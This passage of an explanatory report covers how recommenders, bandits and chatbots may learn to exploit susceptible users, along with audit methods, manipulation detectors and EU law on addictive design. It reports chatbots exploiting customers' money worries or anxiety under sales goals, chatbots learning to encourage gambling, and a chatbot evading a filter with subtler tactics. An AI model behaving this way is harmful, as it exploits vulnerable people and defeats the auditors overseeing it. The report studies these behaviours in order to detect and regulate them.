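| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above the holdout's |

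The experts' reassurance is about business results, such as how many people keep using the service. A two-week test can predict a company's figures for the year very well without measuring whether users are glad they stayed. Short tests also include too many of the most active users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, and may miss people who have stopped opening the app, possibly including those the reminders drove away.

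A holdout has another weakness as a test for *learned* exploitation. Companies often add one change after another to the same long experiment, so the final difference reflects all of them. A bandit also keeps changing as it learns, so a result from January may describe a policy that no longer exists in June. Training a separate copy for the experiment doesn't fully solve this, because the copy may behave differently from the system the company eventually launches.

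To isolate the effect of learning, the company can give both groups the same set of messages, but let the bandit choose for one group and choose at random for the other. Google did this in its trial with Fitbit users. The exercise app could do the same, having first used a questionnaire to find out which new users feel worst after missing a day. The invented results below would supply all three parts of the evidence:

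| | Bandit chooses | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that use guilt, susceptible users | 90% | 50% |
| Reminders that use guilt, other users | 40% | 50% |
| Glad to have the app six months later, susceptible users | 45% | 65% |
| Glad to have the app six months later, other users | 72% | 70% |

The bandit sends susceptible users far more guilt-inducing reminders than random choice would, so the difference comes from learning, and fewer of these users end up glad to have the app. If susceptible users make up 2% of all users, the overall share who are glad to have the app is 71.5% with the bandit and 69.9% with random choice, so a manager who saw only those two figures would keep the bandit.

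A micro-randomized trial like the one in HeartSteps would add evidence on which reminders changed which people's behavior, although such trials usually measure effects over minutes or hours.

The company has to give people the questionnaire before it measures how they fare with the app. If it labelled people susceptible because they had a bad time with the app, the susceptible group would look badly treated under any policy. The company also has to be careful about searching through groups until one looks harmed. If it tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one will show a difference by chance even when no real differences exist. The standard remedy is to search half of the data and check the finding in the other half. Even then, the company will only find weaknesses that it thought to measure.

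Dilution can also hide a large effect on the people a system reached. In the Chinese video app's sleep campaign, the share of people who received a clip was only 16 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the comparison group. Luo and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect on just those who received a clip. If the campaign affected nobody else, the 2.18% rise in total use across the whole treatment group implies a rise of roughly 14% among them.

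### Clicks and considered judgements

An optimizer that exploits people should produce a gap between what they click on and what they say they want when they stop to think. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter without the company's help. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

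This comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. They also left people feeling worse about that side. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site.

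That is good evidence of a gap between behaviour and judgement, but not yet of learned exploitation, since Milli and colleagues compared users in general and did not test whether the algorithm treated susceptible people differently. Considered judgements are also an imperfect standard. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

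A company has an advantage over outside researchers because it can ask new users, before the system has had time to influence them, how often they want to use the app. It could compare their answers with how often they use it three months later, and ask whether they are happy with any difference.

### Training again without the revealing features

If a company finds that its system singles out susceptible people, it can investigate how by training a second copy without the features that might reveal them, such as the hour when someone opens the app. If the second copy sends guilt-inducing reminders to susceptible and other users equally often, the original system probably used those features to identify susceptible users.

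If the difference remains, other features may carry the same information. For example, people who can't sleep may also open the app more often and close it sooner. Williams and colleagues' chatbot could even identify targets from the conversation itself, which leaves no separate feature to remove. Retraining can therefore show how a system singles people out, but a company should be cautious about concluding that a system is safe without the obvious features.

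### Looking for steering in a user's habits

All these tests require control over the system or help from its users. In 2026, George and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a record of people's choices and rewards. It builds on the laboratory experiments with a learned adversary.

Researchers fit a very small neural network to people's choices to predict each person's next choice. A network with four internal units performed best in all 25 rounds of a test on data not used to train it. With so few units, the researchers can map everything the network does.

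The map includes fixed points, which are the values where the fitted network's estimate of the user's preference settles when the same input is repeated. For example, if every input records that the user picked the same option and won nothing, the estimate shifts less each time until it stops changing.

To see how this works with a single number, let L be the user's preference, positive for one option and negative for the other, and suppose that each unrewarded choice changes L to 0.7L − 0.072. Starting from 1, L falls to 0.63, 0.37 and 0.19, and eventually settles at −0.24, because 0.7 × (−0.24) − 0.072 = −0.24.

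In the two-option task, the resting point after unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under the adversary. If these values are log-odds, as the units in the paper suggest, the chance of picking the same option rose from 44% to 75%. In the response-withholding task, one resting point moved from −2.81 to +1.32, and another split into several unstable ones. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of how people respond to winning and losing, rather than pushing them one choice at a time.

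The audit they propose has three steps:

1. Fit a small network to the log of each user's choices and rewards.
2. Read off the user's resting point after unrewarded choices.
3. Compare it with the range found among people whom nobody is steering, and flag users who have drifted outside that range.

People's resting points beforehand also predicted how strongly the adversary would affect them, with a correlation of −0.60. That accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people, which is a lot for such a simple measure. The 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. Auditors could use this measure to decide whom to watch most closely, but companies could also use it to decide whom to steer.

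George and colleagues call the method deployable, but the evidence comes from two laboratory tasks, and they have not reported a test on a real platform, where the method would face several difficulties. It needs people whom nobody has steered to define the normal range. A laboratory can supply them, but a platform that optimizes everything it shows may have no such users left. The laboratory reward was a cent, but it is much less clear what counts as a reward for someone watching videos, or as an unrewarded choice for a driver who has waited ten minutes. People's habits also change for other reasons, such as moving house or having a baby.

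Drift outside the normal range is a sign of unusual rewards, which are not necessarily harmful. A well-designed programme to help people stop smoking might also produce it, so the method is best suited to picking out accounts for a closer look.

### Finding exploitation in transcripts

Chatbots leave a record that an auditor can read. In a November 2026 study of customer-service assistants, Jiang and colleagues tested whether someone who sees only the conversation, and not the company's hidden instructions, can detect exploitation.

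The researchers needed a large number of replies for which they knew the right answer. They started with 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, and asked a model 20 times which option it would recommend. They kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option, then told the model to promote the other. Fifteen models produced 619,600 replies this way. Two further models labelled each reply according to whether it used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the company's choice, and two people checked a sample of 300.

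To measure whether a sales goal leads a model to target vulnerable customers, they used a difference-in-differences:

τ = (goal, vulnerable − no goal, vulnerable) − (goal, control − no goal, control)

Each term is the percentage of replies that exploit the customer's situation. The control is the matching message from a customer without the vulnerability. With invented rates:

| Replies that exploit the customer's situation | No sales goal | Sales goal | Rise |
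|---|---|---|---|
| Customer says money is tight | 3% | 18% | 15 points |
| Customer says money is not an issue | 2% | 7% | 5 points |

The result is (18 − 3) − (7 − 2) = 10 points. The goal makes the model more exploitative towards everyone, by 5 points in the control row, but the increase is 10 points larger for people short of money.

These models were following instructions, so the study is about designed steering. But the formula would work equally well for learned steering if the two columns were "before training" and "after training". A developer that keeps an old copy of its chatbot could send the same pairs of messages to both copies, without involving real customers. A large result would show that training had taught the chatbot to treat vulnerable people differently, but not that they came to harm.

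Jiang and colleagues then trained small language models on labelled examples to decide whether a reply that pushed the company's choice exploited the customer's situation or was ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. General-purpose models that received the same question but no training examples averaged at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Companies that plan to have one chatbot check another using a well-written prompt alone may therefore get unreliable results.

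Those tests contained equal numbers of exploitative and ordinary replies. In a more natural mixture, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 replies, it would catch 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and raise about 32 false alarms. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 7 of 10 but raise 35 false alarms, so only one flag in six would be right, and a person would have to read every flagged reply.

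The detectors were least reliable for customers short of money, who needed them most. One missed 29% of the exploitative replies to customers who had said money was tight, compared with 10% for those who had said it was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting and exploitative replies share most of their words, and both may open by acknowledging that things are hard.

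Accuracy also fell on vulnerabilities that were missing from the training examples. Detectors ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary one 84% of the time when their training had covered every vulnerability, and 73% of the time when the one in the test was new to them. Models used different tactics for different vulnerabilities. They mostly offered anxious customers relief from their worry, while they told customers short of money that the purchase was really a saving. The drop in accuracy is the most serious limitation for detecting *learned* exploitation, because a system that finds its own way to exploit people may well find a weakness that nobody has listed.

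A transcript is also poor evidence of where the exploitation came from. Detectors trained on models with open goals could still recognise exploitation when a model was instructed to hide its goal, but they did little better than chance at telling whether the model had a goal. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies scored 56% and 66%. An auditor could therefore establish that a chatbot had used a customer's anxiety to sell something, but would need the company's records to find out whether the cause was an instruction or training.

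### Tools that warn the user

A similar detector could run in the user's browser and warn them during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built one as a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a reply looks manipulative. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was helpful most of the time, but at ten fixed points it used one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand.

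| Version | Steered choices that people followed |
|---|---|
| No dog | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the group that could dismiss the warning differed significantly from the group with no dog. In that group, 13% chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated than its rival, compared with 50% of people with no dog. The researchers had expected the warning that required a reply to work best, because it forces people to think. It may have annoyed them instead, but with 30 people in each group, the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly.

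People could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. The warnings changed what people did without making them more likely to report manipulation. So a company or regulator that waits for complaints will hear very little, even from users who are being steered several times in one conversation.

The dog often raised false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, about four alarms per person, or roughly one in three, were for messages that were meant to be neutral. Some of those messages may have been manipulative by accident, but human coders found that in only 2% of a sample. The study also scored only the steered choices, so the lower figure could partly reflect a general wariness that would put people off good advice too.

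Better detection would help, but it is difficult. Smith and colleagues cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78% with an interface that read the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply, so it did not have to detect anything. When they tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other and a language model hardly agreed with them, so they gave up on that approach. Their result shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but the dog is closer to what a user could install today.

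Neither tool would protect a driver, because these warnings highlight manipulative wording in text, and a low offer or a well-timed reward contains none.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Most of the tests above need records that only the company holds. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act of 2022 gives approved researchers a right to some of these records from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and study the wider risks the platform poses or how well it reduces them. A national regulator checks the application and sends the platform a request for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

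Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Their examples of suitable data include the history of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of A/B tests. With such records, researchers could split the results of a platform's own experiments by users' susceptibility or try George and colleagues' audit. But they would not control the system, so they could not get results from a year-long holdout if the company had never run one.

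The Act was not written with workers' pay in mind. Drivers have instead used data protection law to obtain their own records, as in the Oxford audit of Uber. People can do this with a service of any size, but volunteers' records don't show what the company offered everyone else.

Companies may also learn to pass whatever test regulators choose. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has recommended that platforms collect safety measurements when they test changes to their recommenders. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines how a platform could improve the number that the auditor checks while the harm continues. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who optimize a system against a published detector will end up with one that passes it, much as the booking chatbot shifted to a subtler tactic once a filter caught its false statements. Auditors would do well to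 keep some of their tests private and change them often.

No single organisation can run all the tests, and each test has a gap that another could partly fill:

| Test | Who can run it | What it needs | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | The company | Random groups and a year or more of results | Harm to a small group, if the company looks only at averages |
| Learned choice against random choice, split by susceptibility | The company | A measure of susceptibility taken beforehand, and users' later judgements | Weaknesses that nobody thought to measure |
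| Retraining without revealing features | The company | The training data and a second copy of the system | Other features that carry the same information |
| Clicks against considered judgements | The company, or researchers with volunteers | What people saw, what they did and how they rate it | Tastes that the system has already changed |
| Audit of behavioural logs | The company, or approved researchers | Each user's choices and rewards, and a group that nobody has steered | Whether the people it flags are worse off |
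| Transcript detector | The company, a regulator, or a browser extension | Customers' messages and the chatbot's replies | New kinds of vulnerability, and where the behaviour came from |
| Live warnings | The user | The conversation as it happens | Steering through prices, timing or rewards |
| Pooled data requests | Users or workers, with researchers' help | Copies of their own records | Offers to people who did not take part |

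## European law on manipulative and addictive design

Several European laws govern how companies steer people. App users and platform drivers rely on different rules, and some rules apply only to the largest services. The closest to a general ban is in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which has prohibited two kinds of harmful influence by AI systems since 2 February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

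### The two bans in the AI Act

The first ban, on manipulation, applies only if all of these are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
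4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

The Act never defines manipulation, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2025) at Harvard points out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines in February 2025 that partly fill this gap, although they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is. Examples of banned systems include a game that learns which unpredictable rewards will keep each child playing compulsively. A chatbot that uses subliminal methods to help people stop smoking would be allowed, because some discomfort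 while quitting is not significant harm.

On the Commission's reading, the ban can cover steering that a system learned without anyone intending it, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude such tactics. The Act's preamble says that a company need not have meant to cause harm, and the guidelines accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. The chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage gambling this way.

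The table applies both bans to two invented systems from earlier sections: the bandit that sends guilt-inducing reminders, and the system that offers £8 to a driver behind on the rent and £10 to a driver with savings. The verdicts are inferences from the law's wording, because no court has ruled on either kind of system.

| Element | Guilt-inducing reminders | Fitted pay offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes, because it learns from responses | Yes, but a handwritten pay formula probably would not count |
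| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, since the message is open but the targeting is hidden | Doubtful, since the driver sees the price |
| Impaired ability to decide | Possible for people who feel guilt strongly | Doubtful if the driver knows what the trip costs to drive |
| Different decision | Yes, for the extra two users in every hundred | Unclear, since the driver might have taken the trip anyway |
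| Significant harm | Unlikely from an unwanted workout | Possible as losses add up |
| Listed vulnerability (second ban only) | No, since a tendency to feel guilty is not on the list | Possibly, if debt counts as an economic situation |

The reminders would probably escape both bans because the harm is too small. The pay offers could do more damage. A driver who loses £2 on each of ten trips a day, five days a week, is £4,800 poorer after 48 weeks, and harm that accumulates can count under the Act. But the company could reply that it had not distorted anyone's behaviour, because taking £8 can be a sensible decision when there is no better offer.

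### The case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for serious risks in their own services and reduce them. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that a technique manipulated a particular person, or find out whether a designer or an algorithm produced it.

The risks listed in the Digital Services Act (DSA) include serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The article that lists them does not mention addictive design, but the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* cites a passage in the preamble about interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

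On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess and reduce the risks these features create. It thinks constantly rewarding people with new videos can put them in "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It also considers TikTok's existing screen-time limits insufficient.

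TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means. If TikTok loses and does not change the app, its parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if it reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

A preliminary finding is a reasoned accusation, and TikTok has the right to answer it before the Commission decides. The Commission appears not to have made a final decision by early December 2026. That would not be unusual, since earlier cases took a year or more, according to Cecilia Isola, a researcher Stokel-Walker interviewed.

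The case could affect every large platform but would not affect the exercise app. The duty to assess risks applies only to the very large platforms and search engines that must also share data with researchers. The Digital Services Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but the ban covers only online platforms and excludes anything already subject to consumer or data protection law.

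### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close that gap. The Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission describes as "conceived in a market that pre-dated the data and attention economy". A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, whereas the Act would be a regulation, which applies directly. It would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, online or offline, wherever the trader is based. The European Parliament and the member states could still change or reject the proposal.

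Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A blacklist would name designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could extend it without new legislation. The list has ten entries, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). An app whose language model invented the message "Only 1 left!" would break the ban on false stock claims even if no one had asked the model to write it.

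Consumer law asks whether a practice leads people to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A reminder that keeps someone on a free app could then be unfair even if they buy nothing.

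For adults, the main remedy for addictive design is being able to turn it off. Stanciuc reports that services would have to let people disable features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". According to the Russian business report *Сова Duolingo больше не будет нервировать* ("Duolingo's owl will no longer get on people's nerves") (Москаль, 2026), these would include autoplay, endless feeds and streaks.

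An off switch is weaker than GitHub's removal of streak counters for everyone. It helps only people who look for it, and most people will leave their counters on out of inertia. It is also unclear how the switch would apply to a bandit algorithm's choice of message, which users don't see as a separate feature.

The rules on personalization are narrower. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets them out article by article:

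- Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or base the targeting on sensitive data such as health.
- They could not use profiling to set personalised prices in a way likely to cause harm, if they know with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.
- They would not have to collect extra data to find out.

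In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the article on advertising contains no such ban. The proposal does widen the general idea of vulnerability beyond age and disability to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That might cover someone recently bereaved or deep in debt.

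In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law took effect, which is a short time to redesign so many interfaces, according to the blog.

### The KIDS Act

Two months earlier, on 17 September, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* had set out stricter rules for children. It would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Those aged 13 and 14 could have "mini accounts" through a parent's account, with limited contacts and a cap of one hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Children under 13 could not have any account, but parents could let them watch child-friendly videos through a controlled tool.

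The proposal would also switch off AI chatbots for minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*) and require platforms to build safety into their products (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). It too needs the approval of Parliament and the member states.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. The Digital Fairness Act would leave an adult to decide whether a feature is a problem, while the KIDS Act would limit a 13-year-old's time regardless of what the platform does with it. A time cap works against learned steering even if nobody knows which tactic keeps the child watching, but it also restricts worthwhile uses, such as spending an hour and five minutes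 learning the guitar.

### Objections to the proposals

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The last point is a real difficulty, since hours of use don't show whether people are glad to spend that time. The first point is weaker, because a driver who works an extra hour to reach a meaningless total has lost something without having a disorder. The law could protect people from such losses under a different name.

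*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC, reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued before the proposal appeared that existing law already deals with these harms. The companies are partly right about the largest platforms. But the exercise app falls outside the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces, and the 2005 directive has no comparable rule written specifically for such interfaces.

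Consumer groups broadly welcome the proposal but want it to go further. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes for the digital rights group EDRi that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Evidence that people tend to keep default settings supports her. If the law required streaks and autoplay to start switched off, people who like them could turn them on, and everyone else would be protected without having to change a setting.

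*EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Euroconsumers as saying that strong rules "only matter if they are properly enforced", and reports Finance Watch's complaint that firms could still pay influencers to promote risky investments. The European Consumer Organisation was more positive, calling the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control of their time and money. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the offline practices on it.

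According to an official figure given by Kitson, problematic digital practices cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the impact assessment's estimate that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. The second figure can be larger because it includes the value of lost time, which is hard to price when people enjoyed some of that time.

### What protects workers

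This consumer law would not help an Uber driver who gets a poor offer, because it protects buyers and the driver is selling a service. The AI Act's bans do apply to workers, but drivers have relied mainly on the GDPR. The Amsterdam action over dynamic pay, for example, invokes Article 22, which restricts automated decisions with significant effects. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has explicitly agreed, but it must let the person ask for human review and contest the result.

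An automated suspension, like those behind the Dutch fine against Uber, is plainly significant because it ends a driver's income. A £2 reduction in pay for one trip is harder to call significant, so a challenge to pay depends on whether a court looks at each offer separately or at the whole year's pay. The GDPR can also protect users. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), argues that addictive design may breach the GDPR's principles of fairness and of collecting no more data than necessary.

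The Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with pay algorithms more directly. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems affect them, including those that set the price of individual jobs, and disclose the main factors these systems use and their relative importance. They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or collect data while the person is not working or offering to work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. That rule could apply to a message that appears whenever a tired driver tries to log off.

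The rule on undue pressure protects only people with an employment relationship, whereas the rules on transparency and data also cover the self-employed. The directive therefore requires each country to presume that platform workers are employees if the facts suggest that the platform controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption may not help all drivers. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors, partly because they bore their own liability and were free to work for several platforms (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). France had reached a similar conclusion in July 2025.

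Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, a step known as transposition. It is not yet clear how many met the deadline. Until a country has done so, its workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments. The directive does not apply in Britain, where the drivers in the Oxford audit work.

### The American approach

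The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's bans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses general laws against unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over interfaces that signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. States have begun to regulate individually set prices. New York requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and legislators in Colorado have considered banning the use of surveillance data to set individual prices or wages. One advantage of a disclosure law like New York's is that a company must reveal that it used personal data even if it doesn't know what the algorithm learned from them. But customers who read the notice still can't tell whether their price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

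### When nobody designed the tactic

European rules differ in what a company must have intended, known or foreseen:

| Rule | What it asks | Would it cover a harmful tactic that nobody designed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Did a purposefully manipulative technique distort behaviour and cause significant harm? | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Digital Services Act, risk duty | Did the platform assess and reduce serious risks? | Yes, on the largest platforms |
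| Digital Fairness Act, interfaces (proposed) | Is the interface likely to deceive or manipulate? | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act, addictive features (proposed) | Did someone design the feature to encourage compulsive use, or could they reasonably have foreseen it? | Yes, if it was foreseeable |
| Digital Fairness Act, personalised prices (proposed) | Did the trader know that the customer was a minor or vulnerable? | Often not |
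| Platform Work Directive, undue pressure | Does the system put undue pressure on workers? | Yes, for employees |

Intention is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, although people still tend to describe manipulation as deliberate. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* warns of systems that "continuously learn how to keep users engaged", but then defines manipulative design as features "intentionally built" to steer people. That definition would leave out much of what the warning covers.

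Foreseeability is harder to settle. The company behind the exercise app could foresee that its bandit algorithm might find a weakness in users, but not which one, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough. If a company has to foresee the exact tactic, it could defend itself by letting software choose the tactics. If it only has to foresee that some users will be harmed, nearly every optimizer could be suspect, and companies would need to know which precautions are enough.

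Consumer law is also poorly suited to protecting small, unnamed groups. The usual test is a practice's effect on the average consumer, or on the average member of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, such as children, if the trader could have foreseen that effect. But a system can find a group that no regulator would think to protect, such as the simulated users who liked red, to whom the chatbot learned to give harmful advice.

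The most awkward gap is in the rule on personalised prices, which would favour companies that never check whether the people they charge more are vulnerable. Suppose an app learns to charge more to people who open it at three in the morning, many of whom are ill or in distress. The app has no record of their condition, so the company doesn't know they are vulnerable, and the proposal says it need not find out. If the company ran a careful test and asked customers how they were coping, it would have the knowledge that makes the price illegal. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of not checking by requiring any company that lets software set individual prices to test who pays more, and by holding it responsible for what a reasonable test would have found.
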